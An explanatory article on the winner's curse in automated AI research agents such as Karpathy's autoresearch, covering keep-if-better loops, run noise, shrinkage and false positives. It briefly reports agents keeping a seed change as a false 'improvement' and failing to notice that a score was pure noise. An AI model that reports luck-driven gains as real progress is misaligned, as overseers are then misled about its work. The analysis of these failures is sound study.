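# The winner's curse when automated researchers screen thousands of training changes

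## How automated researchers test changes to model training

An automated researcher is an AI agent that runs experiments with little or no human help. It thinks up a change, writes the code, runs the test and decides what to do with the result. It is well suited to improving how other AI models learn, because training a language model involves many small choices, a test of one choice can take minutes, and the result is a single number. An agent can try hundreds or thousands of changes and keep the ones that score better.

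The procedure has a statistical weakness called the winner's curse. Every score depends partly on luck, so when many changes are compared, the ones with the highest scores tend to owe some of their lead to luck. On average they are worse than their scores suggest, and some have no effect or make the model worse.

### Recipes, loss and seeds

A *training recipe* is everything a person has to specify to train a model: the architecture (how many layers, and how they connect), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, after each batch of text), the learning rate (how large those adjustments are), the data, and many smaller settings. A *candidate change* is one proposed edit to the recipe. The *baseline* is the recipe before that edit.

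The usual score is *validation loss*. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in *nats*. Validation loss is the average over all the tokens in the text. A token given a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.386 nats, and a token given a probability of one has a loss of zero, so lower is better. The loss is computed on a *validation set*, which is text the model does not train on, so memorizing the training data does not improve the score.

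Some projects report bits per byte instead. Bits measure the same loss using logarithms to base 2 (one nat is about 1.443 bits), so the loss on the token above is 2 bits. If that token is four letters long, it takes up four bytes in plain English text, and the loss is half a bit per byte. Dividing by bytes matters when a candidate change alters the vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, but the text contains fewer of them, so a per-token loss would make the recipes with and without the change look more different than they are.

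Two training runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses. The *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the model's initial weights and, usually, the order of the training data, so changing the seed changes the final loss even if the recipe stays the same. Tiny differences in how a graphics chip (GPU) carries out its arithmetic can also change the loss, even with the same seed. This small variation matters because most of the improvements researchers are looking for are also small.

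The *true effect* of a change is the average improvement it would show over endless fresh runs and fresh data. The *measured gain* is the improvement in the runs actually made, which is the true effect plus noise. A change that does nothing has a true effect of zero, but it will still show a positive measured gain against the baseline's long-run average about half the time.

### The keep-if-better loop in autoresearch

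Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It is a cut-down, single-GPU version of nanochat, his open project for training small chat models. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the code is 630 lines of Python and that codebases at the leading labs are orders of magnitude larger.

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, built the system around three files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. The second, `train.py`, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions, which the human writes. The agent then works through a *keep-if-better loop*:

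1. It runs `train.py` unchanged and records the score, which gives the first baseline.
2. It picks an idea, say a different learning rate or one more layer, and edits `train.py`.
3. It trains a model for exactly five minutes by the clock, not counting start-up.
4. It reads off the score, validation bits per byte.
5. If the score beats the best so far, it keeps the edit, and the edited recipe becomes the new baseline. Otherwise it reverts the file.
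6. It returns to step 2 and carries on until somebody stops it.

Karpathy expects an agent running five-minute experiments to complete about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night. Because every run gets the same amount of time, very different ideas can be compared fairly. A bigger model, for example, completes fewer training steps in five minutes, so it has to gain more from each step to match a smaller one. However, the agent finds the best recipe only for five minutes of training on one particular machine, and Karpathy warns that results from different hardware are not comparable.

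Each change gets one run. The instructions require the agent to weigh a small gain against the ugliness of the code it adds, but the basic rule has no step for checking whether the gain is larger than the ordinary difference between two runs of the same recipe.

Keeping a change because of one lucky score can make the agent reject real improvements later. Suppose the current recipe averages 0.9800 over many runs, where lower is better, and a change that does nothing happens to score 0.9790. The agent keeps the change and uses 0.9790 as the new baseline, although the recipe still averages 0.9800. If the next change really does improve the recipe by 0.0005, it will typically score 0.9795, and the agent will reject it.

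The moving bar does at least limit how many changes with no effect are kept. If every change did nothing, the first would have a one in two chance of beating all earlier runs, the second one in three, and so on. Over a night of 100 such changes, about four would be kept, and the log would show the score falling about four times without any real progress.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. Kahn reports that Karpathy called the older methods far weaker because they had no language model writing arbitrary code and learning from earlier experiments. He may well be right, but this has a limited effect on the winner's curse. A better agent proposes a larger share of good changes, but the score of each change is just as noisy.

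### What the agent found

VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* covers two main sets of results from Karpathy's agent, which are easy to confuse. In the first, a single overnight session of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a 2.8% improvement. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the session took ten and a half hours on one H100, a data-center GPU. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments). The agent also found that nanochat applied no regularization, a mild pressure that keeps weights small, to one group of weights. This oversight had been in the carefully tuned codebase for months.

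The second was a two-day run on a 12-layer model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, or roughly 3%. Other sessions had higher rates. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a plot from the launch with 15 kept changes out of 83 experiments, and reports 29 out of 276 for a larger nanochat setup.

Karpathy then tested the changes from the two-day run together in a model twice as deep. He measured "time to GPT-2", which he defines in nanochat's *Leaderboard* as the time a machine with eight H100s needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE. CORE is a combined score over 22 evaluations. The time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Over five identical runs, the new recipe averaged 0.2690 on CORE, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. Validation loss was almost the same as for the previous record, at 0.71808 bits per byte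 compared with 0.71854, because Karpathy had used the gain to shorten training.

The 11% saving is much better evidence than the search log. It came from new runs on a larger model, and Karpathy did not pick it out of hundreds of competing results, so the winner's curse should have little effect on it. But the saving was measured for all 20 changes together. Several of them could easily contribute nothing, and the leaderboard has no separate figure for each change.

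Others adopted the method within days. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on a model for internal company data, and 35 agents on a network run by the company Hyperspace ran 333 experiments in one night. Karpathy expects every leading lab to do the same with swarms of agents that tune small models. The agents would then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", as Kahn quotes him, selecting again on a noisy score with each promotion.

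### Luck in the run and luck in the data

Karpathy has written about the noise in his scores. Before the autoresearch changes went in, he ran one nanochat training command seven times. The CORE scores ranged from 0.25119 to 0.26765, and three of the seven runs failed to beat GPT-2. He attributed the variation to training being "mildly non-deterministic", and he recommends validation bits per byte as the smoother measure. He also found that a different order of training files could give slightly better results, and that the default order was one of the "unlucky" ones.

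Karpathy repeated his runs for the leaderboard, but each change in the loop got only one run. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last "improvement" in Karpathy's plot was a change of random seed, from 42 to 137. Changing the seed doesn't improve the training recipe, so its true effect is zero by definition, but the agent kept the change because that one run came out well. As adlrocha notes, some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, and the gain from seed 137 was one of them.

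A training change can score well because of luck in the run, and training the same recipe again with a new seed exposes this. Some automated searches include this step. Prime Intellect had agents work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training a small model efficiently, and collected about 10,000 run logs. A new record had to pass a statistical threshold, which Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, said was meant to rule out "seed optimization".

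Luck in the validation data is a separate problem that retraining with new seeds can't fix. A validation set is only a sample of text, and Autoresearch tests every candidate on the same file, which it never trains on, according to programmerraja, in *Autoresearch*. If that file happens to contain an unusual amount of computer code, a change that helps with code and slightly hurts everything else will look like an improvement, even after ten retrainings with different seeds. Only *held-out data*, text that played no part in choosing between changes, can reveal the mistake.

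Testing a model on new text also can't replace retraining it with a new seed. If one run turned out well by chance, that particular model really is a little better, and it will probably score well on new text too. But the chance improvement won't carry over the next time somebody trains with the same recipe.

When a search repeatedly selects changes using one validation set, the recipe can become fitted to quirks of that set, so its score improves there but not elsewhere. This is called *validation overfitting*. A GitHub user, alexisthual, asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as calling the gains "real and substantial", but he was answering someone else, who had asked whether a drop from 0.9979 to 0.9697 was noticeable. Neither his description of autoresearch nor the leaderboard discusses overfitting.

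The CORE result on the larger model is the closest thing to an answer. The CORE evaluations are separate from the validation text, and the average score on them rose from 0.2571 over the seven earlier runs to 0.2690 over the five new ones, with less training. If the two-day search selected changes by validation loss, as the public version of autoresearch does, then the changes as a whole also improved results on data that wasn't used to select them.

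## Why the best-looking change is overestimated

To estimate the size of the winner's curse, suppose an agent tests 1,000 candidate changes with one training run each. It compares each result with the average of a baseline, which it has run enough times to know that average almost exactly. The run noise, meaning the standard deviation of results when the same recipe is trained repeatedly, is 0.0013 nats. Suppose also that these results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so that about two thirds of them land within 0.0013 nats of the recipe's average and about 95% within 0.0026.

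### A thousand changes that do nothing

In the extreme case, none of the 1,000 changes has any effect, and the measured gains are pure noise. We can measure these gains in noise units of 0.0013 nats each. Any one change has about a 1 in 1,450 chance of showing a gain of more than 3.2 units, but there is about an even chance that at least one of the 1,000 will.

The average size of the largest gain is called the expected maximum. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) has the exact formula, which for the largest of n draws comes to

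E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The integral runs over every value x that the largest draw could have, and weights each by the chance that one draw lands there while the other n − 1 fall below it. For 1,000 draws the answer is 3.24 noise units, or 0.0042 nats.

So an agent that reports its best result will, on average, report an improvement of 0.0042 nats that does not exist. The result would look convincing to anyone who didn't know about the other 999 changes, because a single useless change beats the baseline by that much only about once in 1,700 tries.

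The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates it without an integral as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for n from 2 to 100 million. With the same run noise, the best of 10 useless changes appears to gain 0.0020 nats, the best of 100 0.0033, the best of 10,000 0.0050, and the best of a million 0.0063. The first 30 candidates already produce more than 60% of the bias that 1,000 produce, so a small search offers little protection.

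This calculation assumes that the noise in each candidate's score is independent, but often some of it is shared. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias in AutoML comparisons, where every candidate model is scored on the same test examples, so an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't help one candidate beat another. The bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of a standard upper bound for independent noise. The 0.0013 nats in the calculation above is noise between separate training runs, so it doesn't cancel when candidates are compared.

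Luck in the baseline also affects every candidate's measured gain. If the agent had run the baseline only once and that run had come out 0.0013 nats worse than usual, all 1,000 measured gains would be 0.0013 nats too high. The ranking of the candidates would stay the same, but far more than half of the useless ones would appear to help.

### When the changes really differ

Real candidates are not all useless. The simplest model that allows for this has two bell curves. The true effects of the changes average zero and have a standard deviation of s, which can be called their spread. Each measured gain is a true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of e. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the measured gains have a variance of s² + e². Real differences between the changes account for only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that, and the same fraction tells how much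 of a measured gain to believe:

expected true effect = measured gain × s²/(s² + e²)

Reducing a measured gain in this way is called *shrinkage*. Suppose the spread of true effects is 0.0005 nats and the run noise is still 0.0013. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of 0.0014, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.24 times that, or about 0.0045 nats. The fraction to believe is 0.13, so the true gain from the best-looking change is about 0.0006 nats, and the other 0.0039 is luck.

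Throwing away 87% of the result is reasonable because a true effect of 0.0045 would be nine times the spread of true effects, which a normal distribution practically never produces. A true effect of 0.0006 needs 0.0039 of luck to reach the same score. Luck that large is three standard deviations of the noise and happens about once in 740 runs, and the agent has made 1,000 runs.

The average overstatement of the top candidate is E(n) × e²/√(s² + e²). The table shows how it changes with the number of candidates, the noise and the spread. All effects are in nats.

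| Candidates | Run noise | Spread of true effects | Measured gain of the best | Its true effect | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0054 | 0.0007 | 0.0047 |
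| 1,000 | 0.00065 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0005 | 0.0086 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

A wider search finds better changes, but their true effect grows much more slowly than the best score. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the best score by about 0.0008 nats and the true effect behind it by about 0.0001. Halving the noise helps far more. It lowers the best score but raises the winner's true effect from 0.0006 to 0.0010 nats, because the agent is better at picking out good changes. This takes four training runs per candidate instead of one, since noise falls only with the square root of the number of runs.

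The overstatement also shrinks when the candidates differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, their paper of the year before, simulated a choice between three options measured with one unit of noise. When all three were equally good, the chosen option disappointed by 0.85 units on average. With true values one unit apart the disappointment was 0.54, with two units it was 0.21, and with three it was 0.07. By then the chooser was picking the best option 98% of the time, so luck had little influence on the choice. (The original paper had put the disappointment at one unit apart at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

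If the true effects don't average zero, the shrinkage formula has to shrink the measured gain toward their average instead of toward zero. Suppose the average proposal makes the loss 0.0005 nats worse, with the same spread and noise as before. The best of 1,000 would show a measured gain of about 0.0040 nats, but its expected true gain would be less than 0.0001. A harmful average is realistic, since Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that most of the changes models proposed to their own instructions were harmful after the first round.

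### A wrong estimate can still be the right choice

The agent may still have picked the right change despite the bias. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. The mistake is taking the winning estimate at face value. If every candidate has the same amount of noise and comes from the same pool, shrinkage reduces all the scores by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The top-scoring change is still the best bet, though it may not be the best change. In the example with a spread of 0.0005, the best of the 1,000 changes is worth about 0.0016 nats on average, while the agent's pick is worth 0.0006.

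When some candidates have noisier scores than others, the ranking becomes unreliable. A commenter on lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by as much as 20, and the highest of those labels is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds. An agent that has run some changes five times and others once faces a similar problem, because the changes it ran only once are the most likely to get extreme scores.

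### Accepting only positive results

Even with a single candidate, the estimate is biased if the agent looks only at results it has accepted. Before the decision, noise is as likely to lower the measured result as to raise it. But the agent rejects the change when noise lowers the result enough, so the noise in the accepted results is favorable on average.

Hu and Tang calculate this overestimate for a harmful change. In the example's units, suppose a change makes the loss 0.0013 nats worse, exactly one noise unit, and the agent accepts any change with a positive measured gain. The agent accepts this change about 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of about 0.0007 nats, which overstates its true value by 0.0020 nats, or 1.53 noise units. A change with no effect is accepted half the time, with an average measured gain of 0.0010 nats. A change that truly gains 0.0013 nats is accepted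 84% of the time, and its accepted scores are only 0.0004 nats too high on average. A worse change needs more favorable noise to be accepted, so its accepted scores overstate its true value by more.

A stricter bar for acceptance keeps out more bad changes but can make the measured gains of those that pass more exaggerated. The same problem occurs in A/B tests, which randomly show visitors one of two versions of a web page. One published test, based on 919 visits, reported that buttons with rounded corners raised the click-through rate by 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 million and 2.8 million users each and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which was statistically significant.

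The original test was so small that only a gain of roughly 50% or more would count as significant. If the true effect is below 1%, any significant gain from such a test must be at least 50 times too large. Kohavi and his coauthors calculated that detecting a 2% improvement would have taken more than 516,000 users for each version.

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) warn in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that a significant result from a low-power test usually overstates the effect. They cite neuroscience, where studies usually have 8% to 31% power and an earlier analysis estimated that the first reported effects were 25% to 50% too large. Training one model per candidate is also a low-power test whenever the real improvements are smaller than the run noise.

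### Why a best-so-far curve falls whatever the agent tries

Researchers usually plot the progress of an automated search as the best score so far. This curve can never rise, and with the run noise used above, useless changes alone lower it by an average of 0.0020 nats in the first 10 runs and 0.0042 in the first 1,000. It drops quickly at first and then flattens out, as one would also expect from a real research project that finds the easy improvements first. The shape of the curve is therefore very weak evidence of whether the agent has made progress.

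A better test is to compare the curve with one from a search that uses no intelligence. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, compared three OpenAI coding agents, running in a loop modeled on autoresearch, with a random policy that changed a randomly chosen training setting at each step. Saponati repeated each condition ten times, with room for about 50 five-minute runs in each repeat, and compared the median curves. gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.3-codex-spark beat the random policy, but gpt-5.3-codex did worse, which its own curve could not have shown.

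The comparison is good evidence that two of the agents proposed better changes than chance would, but it doesn't separate real progress from luck. A randomly chosen learning rate can be a real improvement, especially if the starting recipe isn't well tuned, so the random curve falls partly because of luck and partly because the recipe gets better. Taking the median of ten searches protects against one unusually lucky search, but the best score in each search is still inflated. gpt-5.3-codex-spark also completed more experiments on average than the other agents, which gave it more chances at a lucky score.

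In a later experiment in June, Saponati replaced the validation score with a fixed number plus random noise, so that no change to the recipe could affect it and any improvement was luck. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 bits per byte. Over 50 runs, the best score should fall by about 0.045, more than the 0.028 drop in Karpathy's overnight session, although the noise was far larger than the run noise in the example here. None of the agents worked out that the score was meaningless. The one that came closest, gpt-5.5, noticed that chance was affecting the results and responded by trying more random seeds.

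### How many accepted changes are real

In the model with two bell curves, every candidate is slightly good or slightly bad. A search might instead contain a few changes that clearly help and many that do nothing. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 changes truly lower the loss by 0.0026 nats, which is twice the run noise, and the other 980 have no effect.

Suppose also that the agent accepts changes at a one-sided 5% level, meaning that only 5% of useless changes would pass. With run noise of 0.0013 nats, the threshold is a measured gain of 0.0021 nats. Of the 980 useless changes, 5%, or 49, pass. The real changes have an average measured gain of 0.0026 nats, only slightly above the threshold, so each has a 64% chance of passing, and about 13 of the 20 do. Of the 62 changes the agent accepts, 49, or 79%, are false positives.

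The 13 real changes and the 49 useless ones are hard to tell apart by score, since their measured gains average 0.0034 and 0.0027 nats. Across all 62 accepted changes, the average measured gain is 0.0028 nats but the average true gain is 0.0005, so the log overstates their value about fivefold.

The best score is much more trustworthy than the typical accepted one. It averages about 0.0051 nats, nearly twice the true effect of any change in the search, but about five times out of six it belongs to one of the 20 real changes. The simple shrinkage formula would estimate the top change's true effect at about 0.0004 nats, when the correct average is about 0.0022. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which cannot represent a few large improvements among hundreds of useless changes. The formula can also give estimates that are too high. Hu and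 Tang found that it shrank scores too little where a few disastrous proposals had widened the spread. How far to shrink a score depends on the shape of the distribution of true effects as well as its spread.

The share of accepted changes that are real follows a general formula. Let p be the share of tested changes that truly help, w the power (the chance that the test accepts a change that helps), and α the chance that it accepts one that does nothing. Then

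share of accepted changes that are real = pw / (pw + (1 − p)α)

Here p is 0.02, w is 0.64 and α is 0.05, which gives 0.0128/(0.0128 + 0.049), or 21%.

A 5% test passes 5% of the useless changes it screens. When nearly all the candidates are useless, these false positives can far outnumber the real improvements. It is therefore a mistake to read the 5% as the share of passing changes that are useless. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer found this mistake in the documentation of commercial A/B testing software and in several books on the subject.

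Ioannidis (2005) made the formula famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He wrote it using R, the ratio of real effects to absent ones among everything tested, and showed that a positive finding is more likely true than false only if wR is greater than α. In the example, R is 20/980 and wR is 0.013, well below the α of 0.05. With the same test, an accepted change would be more likely than not to help only if about 73 or more of the 1,000 changes really helped.

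Ioannidis's example was a study of 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which truly affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a 5% threshold, a variant that tests positive is about twelve times as likely to affect the risk as an untested one, but the probability is still only 0.12%.

The share of accepted changes that are real depends on the quality of the ideas and the accuracy of the test, not on the number of candidates. An agent that tests 10,000 changes with the same mix will accept about 128 real ones and 490 useless ones, so the share will still be 21%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculated the share of positive results that would be false at large companies, using the companies' reported success rates and a 2.5% threshold. At Microsoft, where about a third of tested ideas helped, it was 5.9% in tests with 80% power. For Airbnb's search team, which had a success rate of 8%,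 it was 26% with the same power and 59% with 20% power.

### From disappointed managers to A/B tests

Animal breeders have long used the shrinkage formula. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average, but by less than their parents were, because some of the parents' weight came from good feeding or luck. The breeder's equation, which Hu and Tang trace to a 1937 book, multiplies the parents' advantage by the heritable fraction of the variation. That fraction corresponds to s²/(s² + e²).

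In management research, the idea goes back to *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984). A postdecision surprise is the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the analysis predicted. A manager who always chooses the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if the analysis is unbiased and nobody has made a mistake or tried to mislead.

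James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006 and proved it for decision analysis in general. In one of their examples, an executive is skeptical of a recommended investment even though the analysis behind it seems fair. Her skepticism is justified because the analysts chose the investment with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler recommended combining each estimate with prior knowledge about how good such options usually are, which is what shrinkage does. Gelman and two coauthors independently reached much the same result and published it a year later in "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

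Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this problem in A/B tests, particularly for the total effect of many features. A company that launches every feature with a good test result might add up the measured gains to estimate the whole program's effect. Selection inflates each of those gains, so it inflates the total too. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that even an infinite number of experiments would not remove the bias. Averaging over more winners makes the estimate more precise, but it stays too high. An agent that adds up the gains in its log of kept changes makes the same error.

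The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the arithmetic is similar. When several oil companies bid for the same land, its oil is worth roughly the same to all of them, but each makes its own estimate of that value. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay. In a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska, according to a review cited by *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

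In an auction, many people estimate the value of one thing, and the winner pays a price based on an inflated estimate. In a search over training changes, one agent estimates the value of many things, and no price depends on its estimates, so it can overestimate a change and still be better off keeping it. Bidders also have to consider what their rivals will do, and having more rivals makes the problem worse. In the experiments that the same review describes, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

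## How noisy training runs and evaluations are

The worked example uses a run noise of 0.0013 nats, which is roughly what the acceptance rule in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* implies for the nanoGPT speedrun. Measurements on other setups range from about 0.0002 to about 0.1 nats. An agent that uses a noise figure from a different setup can therefore badly misjudge how much of its measured gains is luck.

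### Where the noise comes from

Researchers measure the effect of the random initial weights by changing only the seed that sets them. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) did this with five seeds on a tiny model of 5.5 million parameters. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0033 nats. Seed 42, which had been used in an earlier experiment, gave the worst loss of the five.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much initial weights and data order each affect training loss in a model with 124 million parameters. Averaged over training, the losses were 0.011 nats apart for runs that differed only in initial weights and 0.016 nats apart for runs that differed only in data order. Some of the second gap comes from the measurement itself, because at any given step the two runs' losses are computed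 on different text.

GPU arithmetic can add noise because a GPU adds up many numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order of the additions. If that order varies, tiny differences appear in the weights and can grow as training continues. On the speedrun, Prime Intellect found that rerunning the same recipe with the same seed changed the loss, though much less than a new seed did. But Giles Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, retrained a 163M model in April 2026 and got exactly the same weights as he had on a different machine more than a month earlier.

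Scores also vary between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through its last 30 checkpoints. Its accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points. Reporting the best of the 30 scores would create a small winner's curse within a single run, overstating accuracy by about two standard deviations of checkpoint noise if the checkpoints vary independently. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints avoids this bias.

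Measuring checkpoint noise takes little compute because one run supplies all the data. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models of the same size, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints tended to have noisier results across these runs (R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but they can't replace repeat runs because the two kinds of noise can be correlated without being the same size.

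Finally, a test has a limited number of questions, and another set of questions would give a different score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of small agents trained to find their way through maps, has a formula that separates this noise from the noise of training. With test questions in place of maps, the formula is

variance of average score = V(run)/n + V(run × question)/(nq) + V(answer)/(nqa) + V(question)/q

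where n is the number of training runs, q the number of questions, and a the number of times each model answers each question. V(run) is the variance between training runs, and V(question) is the variance in difficulty between questions. V(run × question) is there because one run may do better on some questions and worse on others than another run does. V(answer) is there because a model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time.

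Adding test questions shrinks every term except V(run)/n, so even an unlimited number of them can't make up for having only one training run. The last term cancels out when an agent compares recipes on the same questions.

### Seven runs of one recipe

Thomas tested eight changes to his 163M model, with one run each, and six of them lowered the loss by 0.013 to 0.090 nats. To find out whether these gains were luck, he trained the unchanged baseline six more times, changing the whole seed in some runs, only the initial weights in others, and only the randomness during training in the rest. The randomness during training came mainly from dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the model's internal signals at each step.

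He concluded that most of the noise came from the initial weights. He reported standard deviations of 0.0155 nats when the whole seed varied, 0.0121 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0087 when only the training randomness varied, but he forgot to divide by the number of runs for the last two. Applying the usual small-sample formula to the losses he lists gives 0.019, 0.0085 and 0.0061. Initial weights still add more noise than training randomness, but each figure comes from only three runs, and a difference this large would appear by chance about a third of the time if the two sources were equally strong.

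The repeats also showed that his baseline had been unlucky. Its loss of 3.692 was the worst of the seven runs, which averaged 3.674 with a standard deviation of 0.012. Compared with that average, two of the six improvements disappear: gradient clipping, which limits the size of any one adjustment to the weights, and training with more precise arithmetic. A third, an extra set of weights in the attention layers, falls from a gain of 0.023 to 0.005. The largest gain, from a better learning-rate schedule, is still 0.072.

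### How noise depends on the recipe and the model

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) trained a 50M model with five seeds. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0027 nats at the best settings, and up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. An agent often changes these settings, so some of its candidates will have noisier scores than others. Ranking candidates by their raw scores then favors the noisier ones.

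In a search over learning rates and batch sizes, the winning batch size also switched between 32 and 64 depending on the seed. Ajroldi and colleagues then fitted a smooth curved surface to all the losses and took its lowest point, which cut the standard deviation of the chosen batch size from 18.5 to 6.6. This works because similar batch sizes should have similar losses, so each run helps estimate the loss at nearby settings. The method wouldn't help an agent choose between unrelated changes, such as a new optimizer and an extra layer.

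*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared 1.5B-parameter models trained on three different samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation was 0.0002 nats with a batch size of 32, but 0.0032 with 256. The larger batches may have been noisier because they also had higher learning rates.

Very short runs can be far noisier. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) used a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini, where a five-minute run of the unchanged recipe completed only 20 training steps. Runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, or roughly 0.1 nats per token if a token is four bytes long. That is more than the total improvement of 0.028 bits per byte in Karpathy's overnight session, which used a much faster machine.

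In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained 8B and 30B models three times each on a trillion tokens. The largest difference in validation loss between repeats was 0.064% for the 8B model and 0.04% for the 30B model. At a loss of 2 nats, those differences would be about 0.0013 and 0.0008 nats.

Most of these figures assume that noise roughly follows a bell curve, but some runs go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14M to 410M, with a different seed for the weights and data in each run. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten 410M runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics about the weights identified these two runs reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute.

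*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added junk to the training data, and two of four runs that differed only in their seed broke down. None of the 20 runs on clean data did. An agent can reject a good change because the run testing it broke down, or accept almost any change because the only baseline run did.

Noise can be larger still in post-training, which teaches a pretrained model specific skills or behavior. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks building new training datasets to improve disappointing scores, they retrained one configuration with two more seeds. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and this 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The usual error bar, about 3.4 points in either direction,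 covered only the error from having 1,000 test questions and left out the larger variation between seeds.

Some post-training is less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train models to write code. Across three seeds per setting, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models and at most 0.5 for 32B models.

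### Why loss is steadier than accuracy

Test answers are usually marked right or wrong. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points on 400 questions and 0.9 on 3,000. Comparing two models on the same test cancels some of this error, but less than one might expect. In van der Wal and colleagues' experiments, the agreement between the answers of models that differed only in their seed was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

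*SD-Search* (2026) shows how test size affects noise. It trained a 3B model with five seeds to answer questions using a search engine. The standard deviation of scores across seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

Loss uses far more information than accuracy, because every token in the validation set contributes to it and it reflects small changes in probability. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35% but still gives a wrong answer a higher probability, its accuracy stays the same, but its loss on the right answer falls by 0.15 nats.

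The choice of validation text still causes some error. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated this error at 0.0006 nats for their set of 838 million tokens. With 10 million tokens of the same text, it would be about 0.006 nats, more than the noise between their training runs. But most of it cancels when all candidates are compared on the same validation text.

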